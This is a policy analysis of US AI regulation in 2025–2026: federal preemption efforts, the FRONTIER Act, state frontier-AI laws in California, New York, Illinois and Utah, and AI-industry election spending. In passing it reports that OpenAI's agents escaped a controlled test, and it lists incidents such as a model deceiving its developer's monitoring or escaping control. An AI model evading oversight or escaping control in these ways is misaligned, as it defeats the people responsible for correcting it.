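Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to federal broadband program funds for purposes other than building networks, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.

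The order binds federal agencies, not states. States can keep enforcing each of their AI laws until a court blocks it (Farmer, 2026, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*). To block a law, the task force would have to persuade a judge, for example, that it conflicts with existing federal regulations or violates the Constitution's implied limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" and that Florida would go on regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

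No court appears to have ruled on the administration's main legal theories. The closest case was the challenge to Colorado's AI Act, but the legislature replaced the act before any court decided the suits. Broadband Breakfast wrote in June 2026 that the administration's push had "stalled in the courts" but cited no ruling. In late November, it still listed a first ruling as something to watch for.

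On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but doesn't bind courts, and this one was still a proposal in late November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

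Executive action can bypass a legislature that answers to voters. A senator who supports preemption may have to defend a recorded vote, but an executive order needs no vote in Congress, and Trump cannot run for president again. Voters can still punish his party in a later election, but they will also be judging it on everything else it has done.

The administration can also influence a state legislature without suing. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the administration helped stop it. EPIC said Colorado's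 replacement law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

So the administration may have weakened AI rules in two states without winning a case, although legislators in both could have had other reasons. Fiefia defied the White House over his AI bill and still won a Republican primary in June, taking 69.5% of the vote against a sitting state senator. His win shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and not lose a primary for it, though it doesn't show that the bill won him votes.

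### The case for one national standard

The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow AI's adoption and waste money. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts them.

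CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025. Only 131 of them, about one in nine, became law.

Conflicts between specific laws make a better argument for preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, pointed out at a December 2026 debate that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. He added that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would bear especially high costs, as Keith reports. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

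These problems are smaller for frontier developers. Most small businesses never train a model large enough for frontier rules to apply, and the state and federal rules are often similar. Fiefia's Utah bill and the main House bill both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that lawyers at DLA Piper thought an earlier House draft had borrowed from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company that could accept the federal version could probably accept those state laws too, though differences in definitions and deadlines would still create some extra work.

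At the same debate, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then resolve any direct contradictions between state and federal law, as they already do. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a general freeze on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

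Another argument for a national standard is democratic. A company that releases one model nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and California's legislators would then be setting rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. But Texans do elect members of Congress, who could write a national rule and have not.

### What supporters of regulation were offered

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to add protections for children and people whose voices or likenesses AI tools copy, as well as protections against higher energy costs. States would keep their general consumer and child-protection laws, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The White House opposed creating a new federal body to regulate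 AI. The framework only recommends legislation, so it has no legal force.

Marsha Blackburn, who had forced the July 2025 vote, was by then leading a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. This suggests she had objected to the moratorium's terms more than to preemption itself.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that, unlike the moratorium and the framework, would require safety audits of frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make the largest of these developers publish safety plans and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models, but could still regulate how people use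 them.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the federal audit requirement would also end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Because developers would have a year to hire their first auditor, they might face only four or five rounds of audits before then.

Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticized its preemption clause. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court. Representative Ted Lieu of California and the other co-chairs of a House AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix.

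Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising the draft. They introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the narrower bill, according to *ICYMI*, a press release from Trahan's office.

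The bill also gave the commerce secretary a new emergency power to suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days under a final order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve specified conduct, such as the model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

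The July bill was more generous than the June draft in some respects but not all. The summary gives no end date for the preemption, which the June draft limited to three years. (Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year limit in December, but he was probably thinking of the June draft.) The clause also targets the state laws that matter most to frontier developers, and the summary names those of California, New York and Illinois as examples. The revision did a good deal for parents worried about chatbots but little for voters who wanted their own state to impose audits on frontier developers.

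Trahan's outline of November 19 instead proposes floor preemption, so state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants more incident reporting and new audits for cases where AI systems help build their successors. Floor preemption could still lead to lawsuits over whether a state law that differs from the federal one is stricter.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | For how long | What developers would have to do |
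|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version, May 2025 | Nearly all rules on AI | Ten years | Nothing new |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 4, 2026 | Rules on how companies develop models | Three years unless renewed | Publish safety plans and undergo audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23, 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date in the summary | Undergo annual audits, plus continuing outside assessment for the largest, and obey emergency orders |
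| Trahan's outline, November 19, 2026 | Only weaker rules than the federal ones | No end date reported | Also report more incidents and undergo audits of AI-assisted AI development |

### Before and after the election

Most of these concessions came before the election on November 3, 2026, so its results can't explain them. Obernolte offered audits in June and accepted narrower preemption in July, while Republicans still controlled both chambers.

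He and his colleagues may have been anticipating what voters would do, but few voters were naming AI as a top issue that summer, and there are simpler explanations. Any preemption bill outside the budget process needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and two preemption attempts that offered nothing in return had failed. After the second failure, Transformer predicted that the industry would have to concede far more next time. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the act, as wanting a bill "that can actually pass this Congress". Public Knowledge's change of position also fits a bargain among organized groups.

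The escape of OpenAI's agents from a controlled test is a less likely cause. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when she co-sponsored the bill. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) dates the bill's release to Tuesday, July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, and the sponsors had probably settled most of its terms by then.

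The move to floor preemption came 16 days after Democrats won the House, and the election probably mattered here. Consumer advocates had asked for a federal floor since at least the defense-bill fight a year earlier, but now Trahan's party would soon control the House agenda. In December 2025, Lieu had said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard." On November 9, 2026, he said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

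Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that he hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress met on January 3. His hurry suggests that he expected worse terms from a Democratic House. If the election results had made him fear voters' anger over AI, he would have had a reason to accept Trahan's stricter version. On this evidence, the election mattered mainly because it changed who held power, the first of the two mechanisms that Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson describe.

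The timing doesn't establish that the election led Trahan to reopen the text. In September, Obernolte had expected the bill's first hearing when the House returned in November, so Trahan might have reopened the text then regardless of who won. Several AI incidents and the calls for a slowdown had also come between July and November.

Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The year-end defense bill again attracted proposals on AI, but this time House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to China. At the debate on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any federal law would be comprehensive. If Congress does nothing, state laws remain in force, so delay mostly hurts the companies that want a single standard.

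## State laws on frontier AI models

By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois each had a law aimed specifically at frontier developers. Democrats hold the governor's office and the legislature in all three states. Utah, where Republicans hold both, considered a very similar bill in early 2026 and dropped it after the White House objected.

### What the laws require

The three states' laws share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The template uses the same thresholds as the House proposals, 10²⁶ computing operations for a model and, for most duties, $500 million in annual revenue. A company above both thresholds must write, publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk.

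The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, and the other two states' definitions are similar. Each company writes its own plan, which sets how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous and what precautions then apply. The state doesn't approve the plan but can fine a company that breaks it.

Companies must also report serious incidents to the state. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill that borrowed heavily from California's law, has a typical list of these incidents. Companies would have had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a loss of control that injured someone, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would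 not have counted.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Utah HB 286 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | AI auditors, and developers that volunteer | As in California |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | None | Publish and follow, plus a child-protection plan for large chatbots |
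| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year | Voluntary assessments; a state registry of auditors | None |
| Largest fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None for developers that stay out | $1 million, then $3 million |
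| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency directs SB 813 | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2027 (SB 813) | None |

Published accounts differ on when the Illinois law takes effect and whether New York requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that the whole Illinois law takes effect in 2028 and that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But two law firms, Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins, report that the Illinois law takes effect in 2027 and that only some duties wait until 2028. Latham & Watkins also finds nothing like the Illinois audit in New York's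 law. The firms are probably right, since they advise companies on how to comply.

The laws require companies to explain how they manage the risk. None lets a state test a model itself or block the release of one that fails, so the laws fall well short of the pre-release safety testing that most people tell pollsters they want.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the heaviest duties. The state enforces the plan each company writes, so a company that promises little has few commitments to violate. But a weak plan would still be public, so critics and rivals could compare it with other companies' plans.

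### A veto in California, and a milder law a year later

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly one year later. SB 1047 was the stricter bill (Goodwin 2025). It would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and keep the ability to shut their models down. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, weakened it before the final votes, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

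Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 published conflicting polls, so its popularity is uncertain. If most Californians did favor it, the governor alone overruled them by vetoing it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but didn't try.

Newsom had little to fear from California voters, because term limits barred him from running for governor again. But he was no more exposed to them in September 2025, when he signed SB 53. (Many people expected him to run for president, so he may have been thinking of voters in other states both times.)

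SB 53 clearly demands less of developers than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no audits and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, but SB 53 also selects models by computing power.

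Advocacy groups formally sponsored SB 53. When an outside organization sponsors a bill in California, it has usually proposed the bill and helped write it. *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis by the California Legislature, lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, and the Secure AI Project promotes state and federal laws against severe harm from AI.

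The California Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly added the duties on safety plans and incident reports in amendments dated September 5, according to the legislature's analysis. It passed the bill a week later with 59 votes, including one from Diane Dixon, a Republican. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8.

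When Newsom announced that he had signed the law, he presented it as a way of "helping build public trust" while encouraging innovation, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). That could mean the trust of voters or of customers, and AI companies want customers' trust as much as he does. He also called the law a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports, and New York and Illinois soon used it as one.

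### New York weakens a bill after passing it

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. The bill required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul then took almost all the time she had to decide whether to sign it.

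A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. City & State (2025) reports that Hochul's proposed changes amounted to a complete rewrite of the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened a veto unless lawmakers replaced their text with California's. After a stalemate, Bores negotiated a compromise with her, and she signed the bill in December.

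The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% and let companies release a model before publishing a plan. MultiState notes that earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law has neither. Legislators may have given up some of this before Hochul received the bill.

New York's law kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days. The state's financial regulator gained broad power to write and enforce rules for developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the law could become stricter again without another vote of the legislature.

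The state Senate approved the weaker text by 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. A voter who looked up how her senator voted on AI safety would find a nearly unanimous vote for a law with fines a tenth the size of the original ones.

Hochul explained the changes in her signing memorandum, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She may also have wanted to match California's law. Nearly identical rules in two large states make it harder to complain of a patchwork, as President Trump did in the executive order he signed that month. The companies gained from the changes whether or not they had asked for them.

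Unlike Newsom, Hochul was running for reelection in 2026, so she had more reason to worry about voters. She still insisted on weaker terms, then told New Yorkers on X that she cared about protecting them from AI and that the federal government did not. She seems to have expected some credit for signing an AI safety law, but she had less to gain from its details, since few voters would know whether the fine was $10 million or $1 million. This is roughly what Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts.

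### Illinois adds audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to pay for an independent audit. A representative of TechNet, the technology industry association, objected in committee on May 20, 2026, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 two days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to AnIntent, a blog that cites NBC News. Dougherty also reports that the House vote was unanimous and that five Republicans voted against the bill in the Senate.

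TechNet was probably easier to defeat because two of the best-known frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the bill. OpenAI would have preferred a federal framework, but its representative told a Senate committee in April that laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Apart from the audits, the bill would require little new from a company that already complies with California's law.

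Illinois also barred its towns and cities from writing their own AI rules, even though the legislators who supported this didn't want to wait for Congress or be overruled by it.

Scott Wisor, the policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill. He says its main weakness is that the auditor only checks whether a company is following its own plan. A company could pass the audit even if its model is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He would like outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

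Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, four months before he stood for reelection. He said many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Like Hochul, he evidently thought a contrast with Washington would appeal to voters. But signing carried little political risk, because no House member had opposed the bill and two of the leading developers had endorsed it.

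California returned to audits in September 2026, this time with a voluntary scheme. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI models under rules overseen by a state agency, according to the California State Senate. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

These organizations are supposed to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. This is closer to what Wisor wants than the Illinois audit is, but a developer can decline the assessment. Fathom, an organization outside the legislature, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, perhaps because they expected a voluntary standard to become mandatory.

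Newsom also had a reason to sign besides public opinion, because an expert AI panel he had set up had independent evaluation among its main recommendations.

### Utah and the White House

Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, had the most lopsided poll result of these bills. The Utah Policy press release *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children".

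The release doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, and it quotes two groups that wanted the bill to pass, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The question also combined frontier safety with protecting children, and hardly anyone opposes protecting children. Still, the poll would have to overstate support by a very large margin for a majority to have opposed the bill.

A Utah House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27, 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) show that Fiefia presented it with Wisor, who later helped shape the Illinois law, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Most of the speakers in favor came from groups concerned with children, parents and phones. TechNet and the Abundance Institute spoke against it. Ten people commented, and the minutes list only two of them simply as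 residents.

The bill then stalled. White House officials urged Fiefia in several conversations over about two weeks not to move it forward, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A person familiar with the talks said the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs followed on February 12 with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which gives no legal grounds.

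PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, a dated list of each action on the bill, shows that the House "circled" the bill, putting it on hold, on February 5, a week before the memo. The House returned it to the Rules Committee on March 3 and ended its progress on March 6, without ever sending it to the Senate. Two news reports conflict with this record. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the memo came days before the House majority leader moved to circle the bill, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the state Senate.

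If those dates are right, the memo can't have caused the initial hold. The private conversations could have, since they had probably started by then. The memo may explain why the bill never came back. House leaders may also have had their own doubts.

House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government" what to do on national security, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026). That is an odd description of the bill, whose duties fell on private companies. Its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity, and it let companies redact anything that endangered national security.

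At the same time, the House passed another of Fiefia's bills, which would require chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners to remind children every hour that they aren't talking to a human. Republican leaders said they were unwilling to regulate how companies develop the technology. The exemptions in the 2025 moratorium deal similarly covered children's safety but not frontier safety.

More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump on March 3 to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had already said that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). By September he was calling for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, two main elements of Fiefia's bill, but he now wanted Congress to act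 (Gehrke, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026). Trump called such concerns a "HOAX".

Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027, Keith reports. Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits. Fiefia believes the public strongly supports them, but his colleagues worry about expanding government and about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The effort could still prove pointless, because the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would override most of the bill's requirements for developers.

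### Did voters push these laws through?

Politicians may have passed these laws because the public wanted them, or a few committed legislators and advocates may have gotten them passed while most voters paid little attention.

Much of the written record fits the view that a few committed advocates drove these laws. The Secure AI Project sponsored the California law, helped shape the Illinois one and presented the Utah bill in committee. Encode also sponsored the California law and backed the Utah bill. Their involvement may also explain why the texts are so similar. If voters in each state had independently demanded action, the laws would probably vary more, and at least one might require the pre-release testing that most people say they want.

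Similar texts don't settle whether advocates or voters prompted these bills. Voters don't draft legislation, and a legislator under pressure from constituents would also save time by copying California's. Advocates are much easier to find in the records than voters, because official analyses list a bill's sponsors but not a legislator's worries about reelection.

Lopsided votes are also weak evidence of pressure from voters. A vote of 110 to 0 could mean that every member feared angry constituents, or that none expected constituents to notice and the largest companies had no objection. Most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for their state's bill even though the White House had fought a similar one in Utah three months earlier, so they can't have seen much danger in supporting it. But Democrats control the Illinois legislature and would have passed the bill anyway, so the White House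 had less reason to lobby Republicans there than in Utah, where Republicans hold the majority.

The sponsors' ambitions could support either account. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, and a legislator who wants higher office has reason to make his name on an issue on which most voters agree with him. He might do that because voters are demanding action or because he hopes to interest them in the issue.

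The two readings also overlap. The parents who testified in Utah are voters, and they resemble what Zaller calls an issue public, but they came to talk about children. If legislators were responding to them, the rules on catastrophic risk may have passed in some states and failed in Utah for reasons that had little to do with voters' views of those rules.

Three conclusions are fairly secure. Public support wasn't enough to get a bill enacted in Utah, and probably wasn't in California in 2024. Governors could decide how strict a law would be after the legislature had voted, whether or not voters could still remove them from office. Voters replacing politicians can't explain why California changed course, because the same governor vetoed one bill and signed the next.

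Majorities nearly everywhere favor regulation, so there is no state with a hostile public for comparison. The record therefore can't show whether the same advocates would have won if the public had been hostile or indifferent. Public opinion may have mattered mainly by making it safe for legislators to vote yes.

Utah in 2027 should be a better test of voters' influence than any law passed so far, because the sponsor, the governing party and much of the text will be the same as in 2026. If the legislature passes the bill while the White House still opposes it, plausible reasons would include greater public attention to AI and Fiefia's primary victory. If the White House withdraws its objection first, the bill's passage would provide very little evidence of voters' influence.

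## Campaign money and voting in the 2026 elections

AI executives and investors paid for both sides of a campaign over AI regulation in 2026. One network of political groups, Leading the Future, favored light federal rules, and another, Public First, favored stricter ones. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and local voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. But voters had many other reasons to turn against Republicans, and there is little evidence that worry about AI models decided any race for Congress.

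### Two networks funded by the AI industry

Leading the Future is a super PAC whose donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who invest heavily in AI companies. Scripps News found in federal records that it had received $125 million in donations. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which Scripps News calls Public First Action. Scripps News reports that the group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

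| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main sources of money | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and AI safety advocates |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

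The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit and date from the week of the election.

Public First spent more, so a legislator who supported AI regulation could expect industry money to be spent for her as well as against her. But the two networks accounted for only part of the technology industry's spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the campaign, mainly to Republicans. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans. Both totals probably include donations to Leading the Future. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, though he had many political aims besides AI.

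Leading the Future also raised more than twice what it reported spending. Money that a super PAC never spends can still influence legislators who expect it to fund advertisements against them.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight between the networks was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was the first major target of the groups opposed to AI regulation. Think Big, which gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News.

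The network that spent nearly twice as much lost, so the amount of money alone can't explain the result. The attacks may still have worked, because negative advertising may be more effective than positive. Bores might also have done even worse without Public First's help.

Ordinary factors could also explain his defeat. Representative Jerrold Nadler was retiring, and several Democrats wanted his seat. Endorsements and name recognition matter a great deal in such a race, because the candidates agree on most issues and voters can't choose by party. Neither Scripps News nor NDTV Profit cites a poll of the district, which could have shown how many voters had AI in mind.

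Even if the $8 million caused Bores's defeat, the result doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats disliked his AI law. A super PAC can attack a candidate over anything it thinks will hurt him. Voters who wanted AI regulated could also have chosen another Democrat who agreed with Bores about it.

After the race, a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a frontier AI bill might fear $8 million in attacks if she later ran for Congress, or she might expect $15 million in support. The defeat also hurt Leading the Future, because it mobilized AI safety advocates and some donors pulled back.

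Two other sponsors of state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was a sponsor of Colorado's AI Act. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win in November. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th District. But a Republican had won that seat by less than one percentage point in 2024, so almost any Democrat would probably have won it in 2026. The two victories show that a politician can sponsor a major AI law and go on to Congress, but not that the laws won them votes.

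### Why the networks' win rates mean little

Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85% of their races, and the two undecided races could raise that to at most 90%. Public First's candidates won 59%. These rates are a poor measure of the networks' influence because they depend mainly on which candidates each network chose.

A super PAC can have an impressive win record without changing a single result. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance, 42 of the 48 should win even if its money has no effect. These percentages are made up, but Leading the Future had about the same win record, and many of its candidates were in safe seats.

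Both networks mostly stopped supporting candidates directly when the general election came, according to Miller and colleagues. Their money was therefore most likely to matter in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to protect Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a co-chair of the House Democratic commission on AI, from a progressive challenger. NDTV Profit writes that she won narrowly, but Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed" to victory. If the race was close, the money could easily have changed the result.

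A donor who wants access to a legislator later can still benefit from backing a sure winner. NDTV Profit notes that a group that opposes regulation only needs to block or dilute bills, which is easier than passing them. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's network. After his victory, he said that federal legislation should preserve American "innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's position, though he may have held that view before anyone spent money on him.

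Other candidates disagreed with the super PAC network that supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". These cases suggest that a super PAC's support doesn't oblige a candidate to oppose popular rules, at least when he expects to win without that support next time.

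The best-known failure was in South Carolina, a state that Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks to help Senator Darline Graham keep her seat, according to Miller and colleagues, or more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose platform included stronger protections for children online. Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you."

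But Graham was a weak candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. She had taken over the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in July, and she struggled with questions about foreign policy. About 6 in 10 voters in the race said she lacked the experience to serve, according to an AP analysis republished by Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). If anything, the race shows that late advertising can do little for a candidate that weak.

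### What voters told the exit polls

The most quoted evidence that AI mattered in the election comes from NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise says they were a major factor for over half of voters.

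The survey company SSRS conducted a shared poll for AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC, according to Boston 25 News. When several of these organizations report similar numbers, the numbers probably come from the same interviews, so the CBS result doesn't independently confirm NBC's.

Journalists also describe the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write of "data centers" and CBS News of "AI data centers", while The Free Press Journal and Lau and colleagues write of "AI and data centers". Voters asked about AI data centers would be giving their views of buildings that use a lot of power and water, but if the question covered AI and data centers together, they could have been thinking of either or both. Under either wording, a legislator can't learn from the 56% how many people want safety tests for frontier models.

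Voters could call every issue crucial, a weakness this question shares with Pew's before the election. About 9 in 10 voters said corruption was at least a major factor, and about as many said the same of living costs, according to CBS News (2026). With the 56% for data centers, those shares add up to about 235%, so voters on average gave major weight to more than two of these three issues.

The issues differ more in how many voters called them "crucial." Boston 25 News reports that more than half of voters said this of corruption and slightly fewer said it of the cost of living. For data centers, the figure was 23%. That is still a large share for an issue that hardly anyone mentioned in the previous election, and it is well above the 3% who named AI data centers the country's most important issue in an NBC poll in October.

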